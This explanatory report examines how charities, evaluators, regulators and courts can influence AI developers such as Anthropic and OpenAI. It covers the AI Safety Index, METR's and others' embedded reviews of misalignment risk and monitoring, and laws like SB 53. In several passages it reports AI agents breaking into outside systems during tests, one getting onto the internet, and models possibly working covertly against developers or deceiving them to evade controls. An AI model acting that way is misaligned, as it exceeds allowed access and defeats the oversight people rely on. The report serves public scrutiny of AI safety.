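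Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), published less than three weeks later, offers a little outside evidence on that. It acknowledged that chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but it covered ChatGPT and competing products, so it can't show that OpenAI's clinicians caused the improvement. It still concluded that chatbots could not safely support teenagers with the full range of mental health conditions.

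OpenAI's comparison also can't isolate what the clinicians added. To do that, the company would have needed to train a second model with the same methods and amount of data, using examples its own staff had written without clinical advice. If that model had done equally well, the improvement would have come from OpenAI paying attention to the problem.

### Principles written by the public

Anthropic came closer to that kind of comparison in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI, the public vote on principles that Suresh and colleagues discuss. It ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how the public can help govern new technology. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people can submit short statements and vote on them.

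Polis groups people who vote alike, and here it found two main groups. The researchers kept statements that had support in both, so that the larger group could not outvote the smaller one. They removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, merged similar ideas, and rewrote the results as principles for training. For example, a public wish for AI to be accessible became the principle that the model should choose the answer most understanding of, and adaptable to, people with disabilities. About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's existing constitution.

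Anthropic then used its constitutional AI method to train one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability and physical appearance. The two models reflected similar political views.

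The researchers trained the two models in much the same way, so this comparison is stronger evidence about cause than either of the ChatGPT tests. It suggests that replacing a company's principles with the public's can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. It doesn't show which principles reduced the bias, or how much the researchers' editing contributed. Training also involves some randomness, so the result would have been more reliable if the researchers had trained several models on each list.

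The project also affected a real product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. This was one principle from more than a thousand statements, but an outsider can trace it from the public's votes to Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic has since replaced that constitution with the much longer document of January 2026, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Claude behaves now.

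OpenAI tried something similar in August 2025 under the name "collective alignment". More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked different answers to questions about contested values. OpenAI compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec and found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the document, staff drafted possible changes, adopting some and rejecting others. OpenAI also published the data so other researchers could check how it had interpreted the rankings.

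Ranking actual answers avoids some of the vagueness that Suresh and colleagues criticised in votes on abstract principles. But the project mainly shows that public input changed the wording of the Model Spec. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of models trained on the old and new wording. Such a comparison is necessary because, in the ChatGPT for Teens test, answers to the friendship prompts hardly changed even though OpenAI had changed the Model Spec.

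### A test that could credit outside advice

Suppose a helpline complains that a chatbot rarely offers crisis help to people who describe depression, and the chatbot later improves. To claim credit, the helpline would have to show that a specific fix caused the improvement and that its complaint led to the fix.

Separating the effect of a fix from the effects of other updates requires a comparison model. The developer could test three versions on the same prompts: the old model, a new one with every planned update except the fix, and a new one that includes the fix. If they offered crisis help in 30%, 42% and 70% of answers, the other updates would account for 12 percentage points of the improvement and the fix for 28. An outside group can't build the second version itself, but it could track another fault that nobody reported and see whether that improved by as much, although this would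 be weaker evidence.

The helpline should keep its test prompts secret until the developer has finished the fix, for the same reason as the eating-disorder charity in the earlier example. A tester would need about 310 independent prompts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one from 33% to 23%. Running each prompt several times helps average out the chatbot's random variation, but ten runs of one prompt don't count as ten independent prompts because they all test the same situation.

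Showing that a helpline's complaint led a developer to fix a fault depends on dated records. The helpline should send a dated complaint that describes the fault precisely, and ask the developer when it first learned of the problem and when work on the fix began. If the developer's records show that engineers started the fix two months before the complaint arrived, the helpline was right about the fault, but its complaint probably didn't cause the fix.

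Common Sense Media already has much of what it would need to run this kind of test with OpenAI. It published its questions about the teen mode on 18 August and specific requests on 7 October, such as bringing back safety questions and naming a hotline whenever an answer about an eating disorder calls for a crisis resource. OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers on 30 October. The timing is consistent with the requests having influenced OpenAI, but the company could have planned the protections long before. A third round of testing, with new prompts and with adult accounts for comparison, could show whether the answers have changed.

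## Outside reviews of whether companies follow their safety frameworks

Testers with ordinary accounts can't see whether a developer ran the tests it promised, or whether executives overruled the safety staff. To check those things, outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes or persuade it to give them internal access.

### Grades from public documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies mainly on public documents. The summer edition, published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

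The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark scores and news reports. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. They graded against fixed standards and did not rank the companies, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. An A counted as 4.0 and an F as 0. The institute averaged the grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

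| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
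| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The overall grade depends a lot on which domains the institute chose. Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety, and without that domain its average would rise to about 2.9, a B-. A charity that cares mostly about self-harm or discrimination should therefore use the domain grades instead of the overall one.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The better policies gave staff several ways to report a concern, including anonymous ones, but even the leading companies scored at or near zero on some criteria for what should happen after a report. Journalists' reporting also let the graders compare some policies with what the companies did. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company.

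The graders were also unimpressed by outside testing. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and the Future of Life Institute considers some outside testers less independent because developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offered to pay them. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing was timed relative to internal use. It disclosed that testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use".

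OpenAI drew criticism for that answer, while companies that gave no answer may have been doing the same thing or worse. More often, though, companies lose marks for staying silent. A company with careful but unpublished procedures would get much the same grade for its safety framework as a company with none. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

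The index might still influence companies. In July the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely, and by November OpenAI required a safety review at that point. However, the Hugging Face break-in that same month would have been reason enough for the new rule.

An earlier scorecard had the same weakness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the US government had negotiated from 2023 onwards, using a detailed rubric for each. Companies got credit only for behaviour they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had poor security, but others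 may have kept good security measures private because a detailed description could help a thief.

### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports using nonpublic material. For its work on the February 2026 report, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic's staff answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to change the public report in line with this updated review. Such a correction would be modest uptake of METR's feedback, because it would improve the company's argument but not necessarily its safeguards.

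*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) covers misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their work "relatively lightweight". They didn't test the models or inspect the company's systems.

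Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to cause harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that any misalignment the company knows about would do little harm. The report considers it "very unlikely" that the company has missed a severe problem affecting everything a model does. A severe problem that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, but Anthropic expects little harm from it.

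If some of this is wrong, Anthropic relies on monitoring and other safeguards to prevent a catastrophe. It considers these safeguards likely to work against known or situational problems, but only "somewhat likely" to work against a severe problem that affected all of a model's behaviour. The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

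METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues based this judgment mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

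The reviewers' reason matters more than their verdict. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection shrinks as models become more capable, and the company will then need the safeguards and detection methods that METR doubted. The reviewers' comment about monitoring also shows why access to nonpublic information matters, because someone who read only the public report would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than they did.

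Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says it made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and none to its conclusions. A critical review is more believable when the company could have blocked it and didn't. But if a company blocks a review, the public may never know it existed, so veto rights make it hard to judge a reviewer's whole record.

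Anthropic's next Risk Report, due by about February 2027, will be the best place to look for a response. A good response would include test results showing how often the monitors catch bad behaviour, which METR could check.

### Inside Anthropic

METR had already gained deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR staff use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR used the pilot to examine whether AI agents might work against the companies that use them internally. METR could reveal only the non-public information that the companies approved.

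On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement that gives METR staff access similar to an employee's. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They also have company computers and a place to work. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports.

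Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, though both have less access than METR and less freedom to publish. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers another section of the August Risk Report, on the danger that AI might automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR the private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. METR agreed again that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Someone with only the public report would have had little basis for raising that possibility, which is directly relevant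 to whether the framework is working.

A companion assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own development prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An embedded evaluator can therefore have influence outside the company even if the company changes nothing.

Preparing for an outside review can also turn up problems before the reviewers start. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*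 (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic traces its discovery of the missing transcripts to its work for METR, which is good evidence of uptake. The company might have found them eventually, but seven months had already passed. The experts who graded Anthropic for the AI Safety Index in June couldn't consider the incident because the company didn't yet know about it.

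### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
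| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game the scoring | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

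METR and Transluce are nonprofits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the group nor its staff is taking money from OpenAI, which will pay for computing and provide equipment and workspace. METR has long declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Apollo Research offers a monitoring tool, Watcher, so it may have a commercial interest in how companies monitor their models.

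The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a news report that the company Goodfire turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it for more than $5 billion. That suggests some independence, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's researchers report straight to the people training the model, so they could get a fault fixed quickly, but they are much less useful as a check on whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

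Transluce has published the terms of its OpenAI review in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can turn down requests for more access. It sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will get the full, unredacted findings, but the published terms don't require OpenAI to act on those findings.

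Transluce will also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then tell whether Transluce looked for a problem and found nothing or wasn't allowed to look.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, says that Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits. Mowshowitz quotes its other terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can say so.

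OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the principles the company published in September. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI skipped a test, because nobody can use that finding in an attack.

### Access that fell short of the promise

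Transluce and outside critics say the new programme isn't what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages, though some of OpenAI's own models can.

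If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. Still, the rule could easily discourage an employee who wants to report a problem without managers knowing. In October, OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

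By December Apollo Research was complaining too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. The agreement had set a limited scope from the start, so the complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI broke it, but it shows that an assessor can criticise its host while the work is under way.

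### Whether embedded evaluators are a real check

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside testers deeper access. They used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. By then, staff might already have been using it for months, and a misaligned model could have done damage inside the company. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testers can't learn this by prompting the model. Apollo Research wants to do this kind of work itself, so it is not neutral. But the Hugging Face incident supports its argument, because it happened long before any release.

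The same argument makes Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models look more serious. If the worst risks arise before release, the ban covers the models the public most needs to hear about. The oversight committee will see those results, which is much better than nothing, but outsiders will have to trust the committee to act.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the arrangement began, argues that METR isn't independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would usually have to step aside.

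Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where government examiners sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is weak on the point most central to Gyges, because a bank can't ask its examiner to leave, whereas no law compelled Anthropic or OpenAI to admit these evaluators. An evaluator that loses access loses much of what makes its work distinctive, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to avoid offending the company.

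METR's record doesn't suggest that this has made it timid. It published serious criticism of Anthropic's report when the company could have vetoed the review, and two weeks later it questioned whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. The objection about authority is stronger. METR can tell the public that a safeguard is weak, but it can't make Anthropic fix it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

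Embedded evaluators are currently the best source of evidence on whether a company follows its framework, but they are a poor way to make it comply. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger than OpenAI's with Transluce because METR has broader access and less of what it finds is off limits. In either case, readers should check whether the company could veto the report, what it redacted, and which requests it refused.

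### What a charity could do with this

Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to choose a helpline as an outside reviewer. Both companies want people who can test advanced models, and OpenAI also screens assessors for security and conflicts of interest. SecureBio's role shows that specialists in a subject can be chosen, but biological weapons, unlike self-harm, are a central concern of the safety frameworks.

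A helpline might not want the access anyway, because under terms like Transluce's, a counsellor who found that an unreleased model gave dangerous advice about overdoses couldn't publish that. A charity whose main job is to warn and protect people would find this hard to accept.

A charity would do better to take its concern to an evaluator that already has access, and to phrase it as a question that someone inside the company can answer. For example, "Do OpenAI's tests for manipulation include any conversations with people in crisis?" is close to what Transluce is already examining, while "Is ChatGPT safe for people with eating disorders?" is too broad for a six-week project. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Charities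 can supply both for the harms they know about.

Transluce can run some of its own evaluations on the models it has access to, and it also researches child safety. A charity could offer it prompts and a scoring guide, while keeping other prompts secret for later tests. The charity would probably not learn the result until the public report came out. The current pilot may not have room for a new question, but Transluce and OpenAI plan a larger assessment for early 2027 and haven't settled the details.

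The AI Safety Index may be easier to influence, because nobody needs a developer's permission to change it. The Future of Life Institute admits that its grades for current harms depend too much on benchmarks and probably understate harms such as self-harm and AI-associated psychosis. It wants to cover these better and invites suggestions by email. Its seven graders already include someone from civil society, Sneha Revanur, who runs the youth campaign group Encode. A group of helplines could propose an indicator for whether a company publishes how often its chatbot offers crisis help to people who need it. Like the rest of the index, this would reward disclosure. That could still help, since OpenAI and Common Sense Media are still arguing about ChatGPT's hotline referrals partly because OpenAI hasn't published that figure.

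## Laws, regulators and lawsuits as routes for concerns

A developer must obey a court order, though it can refuse an outside evaluator's request for access. Regulators can also make a company hand over documents, pay a fine or withdraw a product. Most of these powers belong to governments, so an outside group usually has to persuade an official to use them.

| Law | What an outside group can do itself | What the law can compel |
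|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Read frameworks and model reports, report a critical safety incident | Publication, incident reports, compliance with the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Read published frameworks | Publication, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Read what developers publish | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
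| EU AI Act | Complain about an AI system to a national authority | Documents, access to models, changes, withdrawal, fines |
| EU Digital Services Act | Apply to become a trusted flagger | Priority handling of reports of illegal content on platforms |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Sue, if it has lost money or property | Whatever a court orders |

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, made safety frameworks a legal requirement. It applies in full to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

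The law also requires developers to give people a way to contact them, but it doesn't require them to reply.

Members of the public can also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The reporting portal is open, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a group that hears nothing back can't use a records request to find out why.

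Most of what a helpline hears wouldn't qualify anyway. The law counts four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
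4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Dangerous dieting advice given to 40 callers in 40 conversations is not a single incident. Even a death might not count as one, because a chatbot can give lethal advice without anyone losing control of it.

Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law's definitions also missed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this one, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, considers the result a mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made this request in August, although the company had once opposed the law.

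The rule that a large developer must follow its own framework is more useful to outside groups. A company that breaks this rule, or misleads the public about following its framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI may have broken the law by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project could publicise its complaint but could not sue for the penalty, because only the state's Attorney General can do that.

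A million dollars is a small sum to these companies, and the rule gives them a reason to promise less, because nobody can break a vague commitment. Anthropic turned its most demanding standards into recommendations in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But it cited competition as the reason, and the timing alone is no reason to doubt that.

SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they speak to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not when they go to a charity. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. A charity that hears from a worried employee should suggest that the employee speak to a lawyer before it accepts any documents.

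From January 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be anonymous, so readers won't learn which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025). The state also reviews some of the law's definitions each year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments until June 2026, but only on which models and developers the law should cover. A charity couldn't have used the comment form to get self-harm added to the list of incidents.

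### Other American routes

The New York and Illinois laws also focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

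Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose whether to give outsiders access, but from 2028 they will lose some of that choice. Charities will benefit only if the audits are independent in practice and enough of each one is made public.

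For concerns about self-harm, a separate California law is more useful. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for conversations about suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. The law defines companion chatbots partly by whether they can meet a user's social needs, so companies may dispute whether it covers general assistants such as ChatGPT.

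Any group can also ask the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained to it about chatbots that posed as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. Three months later the agency ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. The order closely matched the complaint, but by then several families had also sued and the press had covered the subject heavily. The agency can also demand documents that an embedded evaluator can only request. In October 2026 it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post that cites Axios.

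### Europe's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). The Commission's AI Office has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their agents, although lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers incidents during testing. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could begin within weeks.

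A charity's right to complain depends on whether it objects to an AI system or to the model underneath. Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that a system breaks the rules can complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account but doesn't have to reach any particular result. An eating-disorder charity complaining about a chatbot might rely on the Act's ban on systems that exploit people's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. It would have to show that the chatbot materially distorts those people's behaviour, which is much harder than showing that it gives bad advice.

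Under the Act, only "downstream providers", the companies that build products on someone else's model, have a formal right to complain about general-purpose models. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a risk. A charity with evidence about a model could take that evidence to a member of the panel, or to a company that uses the model and is worried about its own liability. It can also write to the AI Office directly, but it has no special standing.

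The Act also provides for an Advisory Forum, in which civil society, industry and academics advise the officials who apply the law. Applications closed in September 2025. Seven months later, the Commission had not announced the members or a first meeting, and 30 organisations and five researchers protested in a letter published by ECNL (2026). ECNL coordinated the letter, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

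The signatories described the Forum as the Act's only formal way to gather advice from all these groups. They wrote that without it, officials settled questions such as which uses to ban mainly among themselves, and outsiders needed contacts in Brussels to have any influence. That favours large organisations over small groups that work directly with the people affected. Even if the Forum were working, it could only advise the Commission.

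### Trusted flaggers

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a national regulator can name an independent expert organisation a trusted flagger. Platforms must then prioritise its reports of illegal content and handle them without undue delay. This resembles Meta's partner line, except that a regulator chooses the members and the platform must by law respond.

Trusted flagger status is of little use against a chatbot. The duty applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, and a private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't do that. Much of the chatbot advice that worries helplines is also legal. A trusted flagger can still report an illegal AI-generated image once someone posts it on a social network, but removing the image doesn't change the model that made it.

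### From a letter to a lawsuit

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked that any federal law on AI have the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards, require independent audits, and leave states free to pass stricter laws. The signatories argued that the companies' voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

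The document's signatories are unusually varied, including Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and groups that worry about human extinction. That range may be why it has less detail on everyday harms. It mentions safety rules for children's chatbots as deserving attention, but its minimum demands don't include them.

Eight weeks later, on 12 November, two of the signatories, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, joined with the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

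The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful: building AI that improves itself, developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The complaint also accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance.

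Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies' own statements. The complaint quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It cites Anthropic's stock market filing, which warned that a catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. It also lists recent incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

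The groups must first show that they have the right to sue, because this law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. That argument has a decent chance of succeeding. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that an association could qualify because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy.

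The remedy, a ban on new frontier models, will be harder to win. California courts can decline cases under this law that would require them to make complex economic policy, as a ban would. The companies can also point out that the legislature considered the same dangers in 2025 and chose disclosure rules. An executive's warning shows that the company knew of a risk, but not that taking the risk was illegal.

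Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The day after the groups filed, no company had answered in court and no judge had ruled.

State governments have brought narrower cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to bar new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. These cases are much closer to what helplines hear. A state also has investigators and doesn't need to prove that it diverted staff time, so a charity with good records might do more by offering them to an attorney general than by suing.

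After Florida's September request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI stopped training that month because one of its agents had got onto the internet, so this was probably the same pause and would have happened without the lawsuit.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can use the courts too. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena for documents to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. OpenAI had issued it while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plan to change its nonprofit structure. In October, NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas.

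Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also asked about SB 53, a bill Encode was then campaigning for, and Calvin took the demand as an attempt to intimidate its supporters. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI told his group to hand over its communications with journalists, congressional offices and others about the company's restructuring. Johnston later said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

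OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had joined the case by filing a brief that supported Musk. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the several groups that had taken up Musk's cause at about the same time, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them.

The question about money was fair, at least for Encode. Musk had backed AI safety groups before, giving $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. The request about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because a group's messages about a state bill are weak evidence of who paid for its brief. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

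Both groups kept speaking out after the subpoenas. Encode signed the Senate letter, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. But both were already public critics. If a small charity decided not to publish its test results after reading about the deputy at Calvin's door, the public would probably not have heard about it.

### Does legal pressure make companies listen?

Some of the best evidence that lawsuits and regulators can change a developer's product comes from Character.AI. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit, helped bring the case. Other families sued, regulators began asking questions, and a year later Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. It cited news reports and questions from regulators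 as reasons. This was a large change to the product, and companies rarely credit outside pressure so openly.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Within about a week, the company announced parental controls. Some of the experts who later joined its council had already been advising on those controls, so the lawsuit may have affected their timing more than their design.

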